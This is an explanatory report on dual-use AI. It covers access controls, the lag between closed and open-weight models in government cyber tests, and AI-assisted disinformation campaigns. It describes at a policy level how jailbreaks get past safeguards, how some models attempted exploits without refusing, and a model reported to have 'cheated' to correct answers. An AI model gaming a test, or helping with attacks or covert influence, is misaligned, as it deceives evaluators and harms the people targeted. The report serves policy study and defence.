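# Wide access to dual-use AI: disinformation, malware, new weapons and the control of access

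## What makes an AI tool dual-use, and why does wide access matter?

In the narrow sense, dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military uses. AI is dual-use in the broader sense that people can turn it to beneficial or harmful ends with little or no change. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) compares it to human intelligence, since some tasks that take intelligence are benign and others are not, and a system that automates the thinking can serve both. Much of the concern today is that people might use general AI models, which write text and software and answer scientific questions, to run disinformation campaigns, break into computers or develop weapons. Companies and governments therefore argue over access, especially to frontier models, the most capable general models of their day.

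Software testing is a clear example of dual use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which AI systems searched for flaws in real programs. One system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, plus some that nobody had planted. A maintainer can use a list of such flaws to repair the program, but an intruder who gets the list first knows where to attack. The intruder still needs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend.

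Chemists use models that predict how toxic a candidate drug will be, so that they can drop harmful candidates early. The same predictions can be used to find toxic molecules, and in one early demonstration researchers needed only trivial changes to make such a tool favour toxicity. AI's ability to persuade is also dual-use. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimated that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely than human-written ones to win compensation. Such persuasive writing helps customers, but it could also help the organiser of an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does.

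The user's purpose determines whether a use is good or bad, but the request often doesn't reveal it. A maintainer and an intruder may ask a model to check the same file in the same words. Any rule strict enough to stop the intruder will also turn away some maintainers, so people debating access keep returning to who the users are and what a provider can find out about them.

### Three ways to get a capability

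Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns, cap usage and close accounts. These measures are called safeguards. They are imperfect, because users find jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), but a provider that spots a jailbreak can fix the model once for all users.

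OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave this kind of control as one of three reasons for offering its GPT-3 model only through an API in 2020. Another reason was to make money. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not prepared for. It had prepared for political disinformation but also found people producing spam for dubious medical products. It had limited the length of the model's answers to hinder long fake articles, but a pilot study showed that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. The company would have learned very little of this if users had run GPT-3 on their own machines.

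With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and run or modify the model themselves. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers and small firms get a system they could not have afforded to build. The provider has to do nearly all its safety work before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after someone has tampered with it, and let small groups try it first. After release, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites can take copies down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined people, who can find or keep a copy elsewhere. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, whether they were released or leaked. Stability AI first offered hosted access to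 its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Specialised scientific tools are the third route. These models learn from biological or chemical data and predict or propose proteins, genomes or molecules. Developers keep more control over a tool if they host it on a server than if they release it for download. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. Most biological tools are open-weight, though, and one survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards. The tools used to be difficult enough to keep non-specialists away, but developers are now adding chat interfaces, and general AI agents can operate some of the tools for a user. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps a novice.

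### What a harmful act needs

Access to a model does no damage by itself. Someone must want to cause harm, know how to do it, obtain the materials or infrastructure, have the practical skill, carry out the plan, and escape detection long enough to finish. A failure at any of these points can stop the act.

AI affects some links much more than others. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, used a survey, interviews and a workshop with specialists to study nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from research through acquisition and production to weaponisation and delivery. They reasoned that AI directly affects a step only where it consists of data or machines already do the work. AI therefore helps most with knowledge, since a model can gather, explain and tailor information that a person would otherwise have to piece together. It helps somewhat with skill, because troubleshooting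 with a model can supply some of what people normally learn in the laboratory. It helps least with materials for these weapons, because somebody still has to acquire the equipment and regulated substances. Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI had brought evolution but not yet a revolution. This is an expert judgement from September 2025, and they acknowledge that they have few historical cases to test it against.

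There are fewer physical obstacles to causing digital harm. An intruder's infrastructure consists of computers and accounts, and the attack runs in software, where an AI agent can do part of the work. Even so, AI may barely help with the step that holds an attacker back. With propaganda, for example, getting the text in front of people is often harder than writing it.

Brundage and colleagues thought that AI tools might affect people's intent to do harm. Automation lets attackers stay anonymous and keep their distance from the victim, so some people may delegate an act they would not commit in person. AI can also help attackers avoid detection by disguising malicious code, while providers use it to recognise misuse.

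AI may enable more people to do harm that experts could already do. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of spear phishing, which is fraud using a message tailored to one victim. It works better than bulk phishing but takes skilled labour for every target. If software does the research and writing, more criminals can attempt it, each can attempt it more often, and they can target people who were previously not worth the effort. AI may also make new kinds of harm possible. Brundage and colleagues' example was a swarm of drones for which no human team could choose every flight path.

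The two problems need different remedies. When AI makes existing crimes easier, the added harm comes largely from newcomers and shows up as a rising number of incidents. Limits on public access directly affect these newcomers. A new and worse kind of harm might come from a single expert group that has money and other ways to get a model, and no one could foresee it from past incident counts.

### Uplift, marginal risk and an invented example

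Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare the results. Researchers often can't test real weapons tasks for legal and safety reasons, so they substitute harmless ones, such as synthesising a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. If an equally capable model is already free to download, one more adds little. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can compound. In a hypothetical case where five releases in a row each raise a risk by a fifth, each increase looks tolerable, but together they multiply the risk by about two and a half. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern.

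A simple formula connects these ideas to access:

*expected successes = people able to try × share who try × chance that an attempt succeeds*

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a million people are able to try something harmful and one in 10,000 does, which makes 100 attempts. To succeed, a person must get the plan right (a 20% chance), obtain the materials (50%) and carry out the plan undetected (10%). Multiplying these gives each attempt a 1% chance of success, or one expected success in total. If an AI model raises the chance of a sound plan to 60% and changes nothing else, each attempt's chance of success rises to 3%.

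| Invented case | People able to try | Attempts | Chance of success, without and with AI | Expected successes, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access, materials obtainable | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% → 3% | 1 → 3 |
| Narrow access, materials obtainable | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% → 3% | 0.001 → 0.003 |
| Wide access, materials almost unobtainable | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0002% → 0.0006% | 0.0002 → 0.0006 |

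The model triples the chance of success in every row. With wide access and obtainable materials, a rise of two percentage points adds two successes. With only a thousand people in the pool, it adds 0.002. In the last row, the chance of getting the materials is one in 10,000 instead of one in two, so better planning hardly matters because nearly every plan fails for lack of materials. A laboratory result such as "AI tripled success on this task" is compatible with all three rows.

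Bengio and colleagues put the actual number of users at 700 million or more a week by early 2026. Most of them could not attempt anything serious. The formula slightly overstates the risk by treating everyone as equally able. The people who gain access as it widens are probably less competent than those who could already act, so ten times the people would mean fewer than ten times the successes. The formula understates the risk for crimes that one person can repeat thousands of times, because it counts people instead of attempts. It also leaves out severity, and a tiny chance of an epidemic may deserve more worry than three near-certain frauds.

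### The 2018 report and GPT-2

Much of this thinking was already in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, AI and security companies and campaign groups, and they considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to let possible misuse influence what they worked on. They also wanted the field to adopt practices from computer security and include more kinds of people in the discussion. Brundage and colleagues proposed studying pre-publication risk assessments and licences for access through a central provider, but warned that the spread of AI software would be hard to limit.

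A year later OpenAI tried something of the kind. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. The digital-rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to the full model in November, while outside partners studied the larger ones. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had monitored online forums and found no direct misuse, only talk of it, mostly from people with little technical understanding. They admitted that state-backed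 groups would be much harder to observe. Survey participants rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI counted the small difference between the two largest models in favour of release, which is marginal-risk reasoning before the term was common in AI. In 2020 it released GPT-3 only as a hosted model. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer again judged a model too dangerous for the public until April 2026. Anthropic then gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their own systems first.

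## How soon do the best models' capabilities become available to anyone?

When a company keeps its best model on its own servers, the restriction matters only until somebody publishes a comparable model for download. The adaptation window is the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes available to anyone. For hacking skills, most public estimates from 2026 put it at four to seven months. The evidence is best for hacking because government testers have run open-weight models and closed ones (whose developers keep the weights private) through the same exercises.

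### The British study of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of this kind in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI matched each one with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between the two release dates.

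Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models matched the same older models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a much higher token limit.

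AISI also ran the models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

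The overall estimate of four to seven months combines results from the two kinds of test. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found a large gap when it tested Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, while OpenAI's older GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

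AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long job. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score overstates what a model could do against a well-run company. The testers also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably makes the gap look slightly too wide. The biggest limitation is that the open-weight models matched closed models only up to those from February 2026. Two months later Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 jumped ahead, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

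### Why Kimi K3 seemed much further behind

Later in July the two institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's next big model, and this time found it "significantly below" the best closed models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

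The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scores how far the model gets towards a full exploit for each. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

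These findings are compatible with a lag of a few months. The July study measured time, while the joint assessment measured the difference in ability on a given day. A short lag produces a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about 35% to 55% as long as the best models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, which widened the difference further.

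CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, a four-month lag. But in the same report, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57%.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. The joint assessment was preliminary, and its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 rested on ExploitBench alone, so weakness at building exploits counted for a lot. Measured in months, Kimi K3 did much better on "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that attack in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. That is a lag of three months if one success in ten is enough, and longer otherwise. One in ten might be enough for an attacker who can try again, but in a real network each failure is also a chance for someone to notice.

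The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar weakness in CAISI's tests. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. A person without special access might therefore get more help with an exploit from the weaker open-weight model than from the stronger closed one.

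### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models improved quickly after July. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the cyber skill as emergent and growing faster than expected, though Axios also reported that Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on exploit benchmarks. The two share a base model, so all the improvement came from post-training, in which developers train a finished base model on particular kinds of work.

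Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but outside testers also found the model strong. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 multistage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and refused nothing, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In a separate test, Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in public code. The model's memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so scores on public code may exaggerate how well a model would do on software it has never seen. Irregular had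 seen the same effect in closed models, so it is unclear whether this makes the gap between open and closed models look larger or smaller than it is.

The research group Epoch AI combines many cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as high on this index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

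Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges, all better protected than "The Last Ones". *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version that began outside the network, Kimi succeeded in one of ten runs and Mythos 5 in none. With so few runs, these differences mean little. Both models failed all 12 attempts at the hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

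| Test | Open-weight model | Where closed models had been | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models on the index | 6–7 months |
| AISI's newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

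AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The last figure in the table measures the gap to Kimi's launch as a hosted model, and the weights came out in the following weeks. The figure also doesn't cover exploit-building, which the new ranges did not test. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had deliberately reduced that skill before publishing the weights. The risk can grow even if the lag stays the same, because the models that became freely available in November were far more capable than those available in June. AISI expects open-weight models to match the closed models of December 2026 during 2027, which gives defenders roughly that long to use the better models first.

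### What a solved task costs

AISI's July study also compared the cost per task, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about two and a half times less. Open weights alone can't explain the savings, because the two open-weight models differ so much in cost per task.

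These prices leave out the money that users would spend on failed runs, because AISI looked only at tasks that both models always solved. The later figure of about $42 for each successful run of Kimi K3.1 Pro also leaves it out. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost $140 when three runs in ten succeed, and $420 when one in ten does. Harder jobs cost more still. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, at about $1,000 for each version, but did not manage the same with Chrome.

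AISI's comparison also uses the developers' advertised prices for hosted access. Anyone who wants to avoid a host's monitoring has to find hardware to run the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. Kimi K3 is bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters by the count in Clark's *Import AI 465*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips, or ten if compressed to half the size. People can rent such machines by the hour, so the hardware is a smaller obstacle for a criminal group with money than for a curious teenager.

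The $0.28 excludes skilled labour, whose cost is harder to estimate. AISI's staff built the networks, set up the software that let the models act, and supplied the foothold from which "The Last Ones" begins. A real attacker has to choose a target, usually get in from outside, recognise when the model has gone wrong, and profit from the result.

### Other ways a capability spreads

A developer can partly copy a closed model by distillation, training another model on its outputs. This requires only ordinary access to the closed model, though a lot of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The article suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's odd mix of skills. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so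 a model trained on Claude's answers would learn programming and general knowledge but few exploit skills.

The theory fits the scores, but that doesn't prove the accusation. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks, which would also make it stronger on those than elsewhere. GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can add through post-training alone, so blocking distillation would not necessarily keep these skills from spreading.

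People also disagree about how good distilled models are. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

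Resold accounts give buyers access to the closed model itself, so there is no lag. A reseller opens accounts under false names or steals a paying customer's login, then sells the use of them. In February 2025, Microsoft described a group that had used stolen customer credentials to enter hosted AI services and sold that access to others. The buyer still faces whatever safeguards remain on the service, and the provider can cut off the account once it notices. Resale therefore defeats identity checks more thoroughly than checks on the requests themselves.

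Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief would have the full model and could run it where the developer couldn't monitor its use. The lag would shrink from months to however long the theft took. The Stable Diffusion leak only brought forward a planned release. A thief with a frontier model would still need a data centre's worth of chips to run it at any significant scale.

Computing is becoming more plentiful, which slowly lowers that barrier. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. They also noted that chips can improve at running models by much more than their raw speed suggests. But the growth does not reach everyone equally. The United States had received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%.

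Developers are also getting more ability out of the same hardware. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 but is much better at hacking, so people with the machines to run the older model could run a more capable one a few months later. But the best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are large. A skill therefore usually becomes available to well-equipped groups first, and to people with an ordinary computer only after someone has built it into a smaller model.

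### Why the gap in biology may be different

AISI warned against applying its July estimate to other fields, and the scores for GLM-5.2 support that warning. The model scored less than half as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but nearly matched it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where CAISI gave it 91.4% against 92.9%. The two results would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether open-weight models have caught up in biology.

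Neither test establishes how useful a model is to someone working with dangerous organisms. In a cyber test, the computer can check whether the attack worked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers biology and chemistry through open-ended questions, written protocols and help with laboratory problems, but someone who gets good answers still has to do the physical work. An open-weight model could match a closed one on these tasks while both gave a novice little practical help, or it could give worse advice where it matters most.

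Safeguards also differ by field. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Because most specialised biological tools are open-weight, some of their capabilities may become openly available without first appearing in a closed model.

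## Has AI made disinformation campaigns cheaper or more persuasive?

Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. AI has clearly made it cheaper to produce. In experiments, AI also persuades people better than human experts do, though most of the effect fades within months. Tailoring arguments to each listener has added little to their persuasiveness. Getting people to see the material is still hard, and the operations that managed it in 2026 relied largely on old methods.

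The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones matters less for disinformation than for hacking. Russian-linked propagandists were already using OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023, and researchers have since made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger closed one.

### Cheaper content

Before language models, a large disinformation campaign needed a large staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing posts, memes, comments and fake personas around the 2016 American election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the team published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height, or two to three per person.

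The best field evidence on what AI changes comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost everything the site posted before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it, and analyses 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories nearly word for word, largely from the Russian state outlet RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. Its operators then used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which to use. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake.

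The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even when measured against the busier months before a summer lull. Its range of topics widened, and it gave more attention to guns and crime even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

This is one site, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time. Nobody outside the operation knows what it spent. Copying and pasting was already cheap, so AI can't have saved much on writing, but it let the operators rewrite material from ordinary news outlets in the tone they wanted. Most of that material was there to make the site look genuine. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, including one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Members of Congress and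 tens of thousands of social media users repeated that story. AI made the rewritten news cheaper to produce, but it is unclear how much it contributed to the invented stories that spread.

Cheap content also makes an operation easier to start and replace. After DC Weekly was exposed, the people behind it quickly set up several similar sites. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

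### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI and several universities, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a chat in which one of 19 models argued for an assigned position. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the experiments covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

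Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

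The models were more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Most known influence operations produce posts and articles, which don't get that advantage.

Model size mattered less than post-training. Using ten times as much computing in the initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore get most of the persuasive ability of a much larger model without a provider monitoring its use.

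Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
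|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the debaters came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Because the sums were so small, this is weak evidence about larger sacrifices.

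Most of the change in opinion did not last. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Such a short-lived effect would matter most shortly before a vote, unless repeated conversations can sustain it. Nobody has tested that properly.

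### How skill with facts can serve falsehood

The models in both sets of experiments persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, but accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. In the most persuasive setups, models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, which is six or seven false claims. In the average setup, they made 5.6 claims and got 16% wrong, which is about one.

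The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They think the errors may be a by-product of producing so much evidence so quickly. A model that runs out of solid evidence for a position may invent more.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. A propagandist therefore loses little by letting the model make mistakes. A propagandist can also mislead with only true claims by leaving out whatever counts against the conclusion, and checking each claim would not catch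 the omission.

The same ability can correct false beliefs, and other researchers have used chatbots to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political persuasion by humans is already selective or misleading. Whether AI leaves the public worse informed depends on what its arguments replace.

### Fake scholarship

Propagandists have long presented their claims as research. AI might let them write fake papers in bulk, but in a case from August 2026 the operators found it easier to copy real ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that people in Russia were promoting with ChatGPT. Its website claimed well-known thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and published a "sovereignty index"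 that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name, including a paper on migration attributed to a professor of food science.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly for social media posts that promoted the site. The posts got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings and kept publishing, and UNICEF denied being the institute's partner.

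AI-written papers add little risk when an operator only wants a website to look scholarly, because genuine papers are free to copy and more convincing. The risk is greater when the operator needs a paper with a particular false finding, since no genuine paper will contain it. The Burke Institute's index and country reports supplied findings of this kind, but OpenAI found that its models had not written the reports.

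### Targeting

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalised arguments from AI were only slightly more persuasive than good general ones. Many people have feared that AI would find the argument most likely to work on each individual. To test this, the researchers gave models a person's opinion and reasons for it, and trained models on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

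AI helps more with sounding like a local. The Russians promoting the Burke Institute asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. The institute's website, which they did not write with ChatGPT, called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. DC Weekly used AI to turn Russian state media stories into English. Fluent language removes a clue that readers and editors used to rely on, and it lets an operation target countries where it has no native speakers.

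### What spread in 2026

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity confined to one platform and its own small audience, to 6. In May 2024, none of the five operations it had exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Burke Institute scored a low 3. Then, in October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation the company rated 5 and an Iranian one it rated 4.

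The Russian operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that the operators released during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

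The operation's widest effect began in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

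Little of this depended on AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors, some of which took credit for events the operators had not caused. They also used it to write scripts and fake leaked documents. Most of the think tank's published work was original research by its unwitting staff. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

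AI mattered more to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Around a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies.

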